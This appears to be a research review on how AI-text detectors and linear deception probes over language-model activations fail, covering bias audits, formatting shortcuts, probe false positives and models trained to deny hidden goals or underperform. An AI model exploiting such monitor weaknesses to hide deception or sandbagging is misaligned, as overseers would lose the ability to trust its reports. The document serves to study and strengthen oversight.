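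The TOEFL result is more convincing than the American one. ChatGPT had written part of every edited essay, so a good detector should rate the edited versions as more likely to be AI-written. The American result could therefore come from ChatGPT's own style rather than from simpler words. That can't explain the TOEFL result, because those essays were rated less likely to be AI-written after ChatGPT edited them. Even so, ChatGPT may have changed more than vocabulary.

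Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors used GPT-2, which was already old. Later results with the same kind of edit showed the opposite effect. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports that after AI polishing for readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of letters to a dermatology journal, whatever the writers' language background. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) reports that the detectors had classified 97% to 100% of the letters as human before polishing. The flags after polishing are not clearly mistakes, since AI had edited the letters.

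### When a person does the editing

Human editors avoid this difficulty. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers from an editing company, each before and after a professional had revised it. The company's rules allowed AI only for catching mechanical errors. One of the three authors works there. They ran 13 detectors on both versions. These are some of the results for documents from before ChatGPT, when every flag was almost certainly a mistake:

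| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Predictability | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | Predictability | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made some detectors flag text more often and others less often. A second table in the paper gives different sizes for some of these changes, such as 13 points for MAGE instead of 9, but the directions are the same for the first four detectors. The rates themselves mean little, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them. They also tested no machine-written text, so Binoculars may have looked fair only because it flagged almost nothing at that threshold.

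Editors change grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure together, so these results do not show which change mattered. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, corrected only the grammar of essays by non-native speakers, and this raised a detector's estimated probability of AI authorship by 0.15 to 0.21. Edits to newspaper articles that were already clean had almost no effect, so editing alone did not cause the increase.

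This result and that of Liang and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Learners' essays often have both a limited vocabulary, which makes them more predictable, and grammatical mistakes, which make them less predictable. A detector that relies on predictability would respond to these two features in opposite ways, so "non-native writing" is too coarse a description of what it relies on.

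Smirnov argues that detectors mostly measure how typical a text is, using a direction already present in the language model before it is trained as a detector. On text from new generators, a simple probe on the model's activations before this training achieved 76% of the trained detector's above-chance performance. This would also explain why one trained detector, at its default threshold, flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students. None of the fixes Smirnov tried removed this bias without weakening detection of text from new generators or moving the harm to another group.

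Detectors are still biased against learners of English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a comparison in which sixteen systems flagged learners' essays more often. The benchmark *BAID* (2025) extends such comparisons to seven dimensions, including dialect, age and formality. Comparisons between groups can show that a gap exists, but they don't identify its cause. Chambers and Kelley found that an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap remained after they adjusted for length, perplexity and variation in sentence length.

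### Changing only the line breaks

The most careful test of a single property concerns formatting. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) noticed that human abstracts in some benchmarks had kept the short lines of their source files, while the machine-written ones were single blocks of text. Four formatting features were enough to separate the two almost perfectly. The data therefore contain a shortcut, but a detector might not use it.

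To find out, they gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks, spacing and punctuation style typical of human-written ones, and used a program to confirm that every letter and digit stayed the same. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the typical machine style. On three sets of abstracts, the human formatting reversed between 42% and 58% of one public detector's correct verdicts, beyond the effect of the control. That detector had identified fewer than half of the abstracts, so the average fall in its score, 0.20 to 0.27, is the safer measure. A second detector relied on formatting less, and RADAR's average score hardly changed.

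In one collection the machine texts, rather than the human ones, had line breaks, which made it an unusually good check. Removing the line breaks raised the first detector's score, as expected if it treats them as a sign of a human author.

These edits measure how often detectors miss machine-written text. The same reliance could also harm people, for example if a web form strips the line breaks from a student's essay and a detector then flags it as machine-written. Checking for this would require a test on human writing.

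### An audit of false accusations

Almost none of this evidence comes from optimized flips. The SHAP study uses attribution, and Kuznetsov and colleagues use associations and steering. Dugan and colleagues combine attribution with rewrites that target features they had already found. In the remaining experiments, researchers chose the edit in advance. The closest to an optimized flip is another test by Dugan and colleagues, in which a language model used the feature list to revise whole texts, but they ran it to check that the list was complete.

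An audit that answered the question directly would edit one property at a time in text that people certainly wrote, and count the accusations:

1. Collect texts from before ChatGPT by many kinds of writer, and set the detector's threshold where its users set it.
2. List candidate properties, such as paragraph breaks, grammatical mistakes, rare words, hedges and sentences that begin with "I".
3. Add the property to some texts and remove it from others, without changing the meaning. A simple rule can handle formatting, and human editors can do the rest.
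4. Make control edits of the same size that leave the property alone.
5. Have readers who don't know the verdicts confirm that the meaning is unchanged.

A language model should not make the edits, because the text would no longer be purely human-written. This rules out the rewriting tools in RATE and UNMASK, at least for measuring false accusations.

Optimized flips could help with the second step. If a detector's internals are available, a search could start from human-written texts and look for the smallest acceptable edit that gets each one flagged. Any pattern in those edits would be a candidate for the other steps, which would use new texts.

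If b texts are flagged only after the edit and c only before it, the edit changes the false accusation rate among n texts by

(b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If an edit raises the rate from 1.0% to 1.5% among 10,000 texts, with b = 70 and c = 20, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. With 500 texts and the same proportions, it would run from below zero to 1.3 points, so the audit needs thousands of texts to detect an increase this small. Measuring changes in the detector's score would reveal smaller effects, but the accused person receives the verdict.

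How much a property contributes to the gap in false accusation rates between two groups also depends on how common it is in each. If the property adds two percentage points to the rate for essays that have it, in both groups, and 60% of one group's essays have it against 20% of the other's, it contributes 0.8 points to the gap.

A detector's developers could then add the edited texts to its training data, still labelled as human. A simpler fix for formatting is to standardise it before training. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy did this, detectors trained on the flawed benchmarks improved their F1 score, averaged over both classes, from 0.33 to 0.65 on clean benchmarks. A detector that gives every text the same verdict scores 0.33 on balanced data. Reliance on predictability may be much harder to correct if Smirnov is right that detecting new generators depends on it.

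A list of the features a detector relies on also helps people who want to evade it. Auditors could therefore publish the false accusation rates and the broad kinds of writing at risk, and give the detailed list only to the developers and those who decide appeals.

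## Can the method show what a deception probe detects?

An auditor who suspects that an AI-text detector relies on line breaks can remove them and see whether the verdict changes. A deception probe is harder to test because its input is a language model's activations, not text. The auditor could search for a change to the activations that flips the verdict, but would know the result in advance if the probe is linear.

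### The smallest change is the probe itself

The closed-form solution showed that, for a linear overseer, the smallest change that flips the verdict is along the weights, w, for every input. Anyone who has the probe can already read w, so searching for this direction reveals nothing new.

What remains unknown is which properties of a text move the activations along w. If h̄(x) is the average activation for a text x, editing the text to x′ changes the score by

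w · (h̄(x′) − h̄(x)).

A lie might move the average in this direction, but so might a sarcastic tone or the word "deceptive", and the weights alone do not show which.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it, and looked for another. They found from 20 to nearly 100 such directions, depending on the model, so a probe's weights are one of many possible solutions to the same training problem. This differs from the easiest case that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes, in which a model has a single feature that is active whenever it deceives, and a probe could learn that feature.

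The language model may not use the probe's direction, as Tiwari and colleagues found for much of what their truthfulness probe relied on. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) tested for this by changing activations until a probe's output changed, then checking whether the model's own output changed too. Even if the model's output does change, the effect could come from a pathway that is normally dormant.

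### What an instruction pair teaches

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied a common kind of deception probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors had introduced. Training it takes four steps:

1. Take a factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Present it as a language model's response to two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person.
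3. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe sees only "The blue whale is the" and not the claim itself.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts, and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

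They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt pair | 0.689 | – |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best deception type for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The larger gain is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on it. The highest of 16 noisy scores will look good even if all the probes are equally useful. But the choice was not mostly noise. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. On artificial datasets for each type of deception, the matching probe was among the best three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with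 three expected by chance.

More varied training does not seem to produce a good general probe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained probes for 31 language models on Natarajan and colleagues' varied pairs. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared) was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original pair.

Because the probes' results depend heavily on the prompts and little on the facts, Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The variance figures do not support this conclusion. Both prompts in a pair come with the same statement, so the facts cannot help the probe tell the prompts apart, and changing the facts should make little difference whatever the probe detects. A probe that merely responded to the mention of deception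 would also depend heavily on the prompt.

The names of the 16 types are also a poor guide to what each probe detects. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that many of the prompts lead to the same few directions.

### Honest texts that look deceptive

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human-like misbehaviour in AI needs stronger evidence. As one demonstration, they tested two of the original probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-played scenarios with an incentive to lie. They wrote test cases that kept features common in deceptive text but involved no attempt to mislead the user. Every flag was therefore a false positive:

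| Honest responses | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "Wrong Answers Only", counterfactual statements, an actor reciting a lie | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% | 96% |
| An alien's view of Earth, a paraphrase of a lie, a translation of a lie | Below 36% | Below 36% |

These are hand-designed counterfactual tests. In the clearest one, the recital, a student gives a teacher a false excuse: "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In the edited case, an actor rehearses the same line. The words of the response stay the same but the intent to deceive the listener disappears, so a probe for that intent should change its verdict. Both probes usually kept flagging the line. The usual search looks for a change that flips the verdict, while this test starts with a change that should flip it and checks whether it does.

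Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes do not detect a high-level intent to deceive and cannot distinguish lying from acting in a play. They suggest that the probes respond to role-play, false information or deception as a topic, and caution that other probes may behave differently.

Their results don't separate these explanations. The prompt for the recital mentions a "dramatic scene" and a "fabricated excuse", so it changes more than the intent. Paraphrases and translations also repeat lies, yet the probes flagged them much less often, possibly because the model added remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version". The probes average their scores over the whole response, so ordinary assistant text could dilute the effect of the lie. Deleting the remarks would test this. The alien set may also contain fewer falsehoods, since in the published example the alien correctly names Russia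 as the largest country.

The rates also depend on the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that the original code had not calculated the threshold as the paper described. Correcting the error cut the share of deceptive role-play responses that the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%. A stricter threshold would also lower false positives. Comparing each edited text's score with its original's score would avoid this dependence on the threshold.

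### Intent, truth or obedience?

The false positives for sarcasm and "Wrong Answers Only" are stronger evidence than the recital against the view that the probe detects intent to deceive, because nobody in those cases is trying to deceive anyone. In the recital, the model may represent the character's intent to deceive, and a probe could detect that someone in the scene is lying without distinguishing the character from the model.

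A more controlled test points to another explanation, that the probe may be detecting the character prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters such as a conspiracy theorist. The instruction-pair probe separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUC of 0.862, but all of the false answers and none of the true ones came with a character prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the AUC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

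They also tested cases where the model could either answer truthfully or follow the instruction, but not both. In one example, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. It can give the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", or the wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". The instruction-pair probe had an AUC of 0.170 for picking out the true answers, so in 83% of comparisons it rated the true answer as more deceptive than the false one.

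Suppose that being true adds a points to a response's honesty score and following the instruction adds b points. This test indicates that b is usually larger than a, but not that a is zero. Adding "[13]" and "(11)" to the comparison would measure both effects.

Obedience would also explain a case from Natarajan and colleagues. They told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model answered a question about faulty software truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may flag true answers when the role calls for a lie. If so, it measures whether the model follows its role, which is hard to describe as deceptive intent.

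Part of the disagreement is about what a probe should detect. When a model playing a medieval peasant states a false belief, Gupta and colleagues count the statement as honest because the character believes it. Von Klinski and colleagues count a similar statement as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Flagging such a statement is therefore a false positive only under Gupta and colleagues' definition.

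Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, offer limited help in deciding between the readings. They trained linear probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of these, and tested them on four kinds of lie. No type of training data was best on every test, and the mixture was never best. This supports Natarajan and colleagues' claim that deception is varied, but it does not show what the probes detect.

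One of the study's results does count against the idea that a single direction represents deceptive intent. When a model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, the standard linear probe had an AUC of 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at another, which means it mostly rated honest responses as more deceptive than the false denials. The reversal was weaker on another language model, where the AUC was 0.35. The study did not test for statistical significance.

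Doubtful labels weaken the evidence from a different dataset in the study, in which models choose wrong answers to avoid helping with harm. Cooney and colleagues checked one model's responses and disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If such errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, they multiply the AUC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 0.34 − 0.13 = 0.53. A probe with a true AUC of 0.9 would then appear to have one of 0.71. Errors at this rate could make a good probe look weak, but they could not push its AUC below 0.5.

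Some newer work avoids claims about intent. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false. In their best control, two fine-tuned versions of a language model denied a hidden goal in the same words, but only one had the goal. A probe distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.995, which no feature of the text could explain. However, the two versions had different weights, so the fine-tuning itself might have shifted the scores. Comparing each model's denial of its own goal with its denials of goals it lacked avoids this problem, and the AUC was then above 0.9 for five of eight models. The probe in these tests was a small neural network, so its gradient can differ between responses, and a search through activations could reveal something that the probe's weights do not.

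### What a search over text edits would add

The hand-made tests cover only features that someone has thought of. As with AI-text detectors, a search could start from honest responses that a probe doesn't flag and look for the smallest edits that make it flag them. It could choose the edits as the trigger-word searches did, using gradients from the probe's score back through the language model to the tokens. For the recital, a search might show whether the false excuse, the stage setting or the word "fabricated" affects the probe's score most.

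Running the same search separately on each of the 16 probes from Natarajan and colleagues would test the intent reading. If the evasion and forgery probes detect different intents, different edits should affect them. If the same change of tone triggers both, their names describe the training prompts rather than what the probes detect.

The activations could supply further candidates. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split a model's activations into the 100 directions along which they varied most. A language model read the texts at both ends of each direction, described the contrast, and judged whether it would apply to other kinds of deception. Using only the 19 most promising directions raised the probe's AUC from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.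 The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily seemed to reflect surface features of its training data. Yoo and Skapars did not test these descriptions causally, but text edits could.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could keep the sentence about the grandmother's surgery fixed and edit only its context. The table shows whether each kind of probe should flag it:

| Context | Detects intent to deceive | Detects falsehood | Detects deception as a topic |
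|---|---|---|---|
| A student invents the surgery as an excuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A student wrongly believes that it took place | No | Yes | No |
| It took place, but the teacher accuses the student of lying | No | No | Yes |
| It took place and nobody doubts it | No | No | No |

Any feature that the search suggests would have to pass the general tests described earlier, and a probe needs further controls. When researchers supply the response, the model may find it unlikely, and the probe may react to that. In von Klinski and colleagues' test that made false answers more likely than true ones, the instruction-pair probe's AUC was 0.399. Control edits should therefore change as many tokens as the edits being tested and make the response equally unlikely. The probes also average over tokens, so a longer response could look more honest merely because it contains more neutral text. To check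 for this, researchers should record each token's score.

The edited response must also remain honest. People who don't know the probe's verdict could check that the edit adds no attempt to mislead, and researchers could ask the model the same factual question in a neutral context to see what it believes. The final tests should use responses that the model writes itself.

Researchers could test the search on a probe that they know relies on a particular feature. They could train the probe on data in which every deceptive response is sarcastic and every honest one is plain, then use plain lies and sarcastic truths to confirm that it has learned to detect sarcasm. If the search works, someone who does not know what the probe learned should be able to identify sarcasm from the edits that the search returns.
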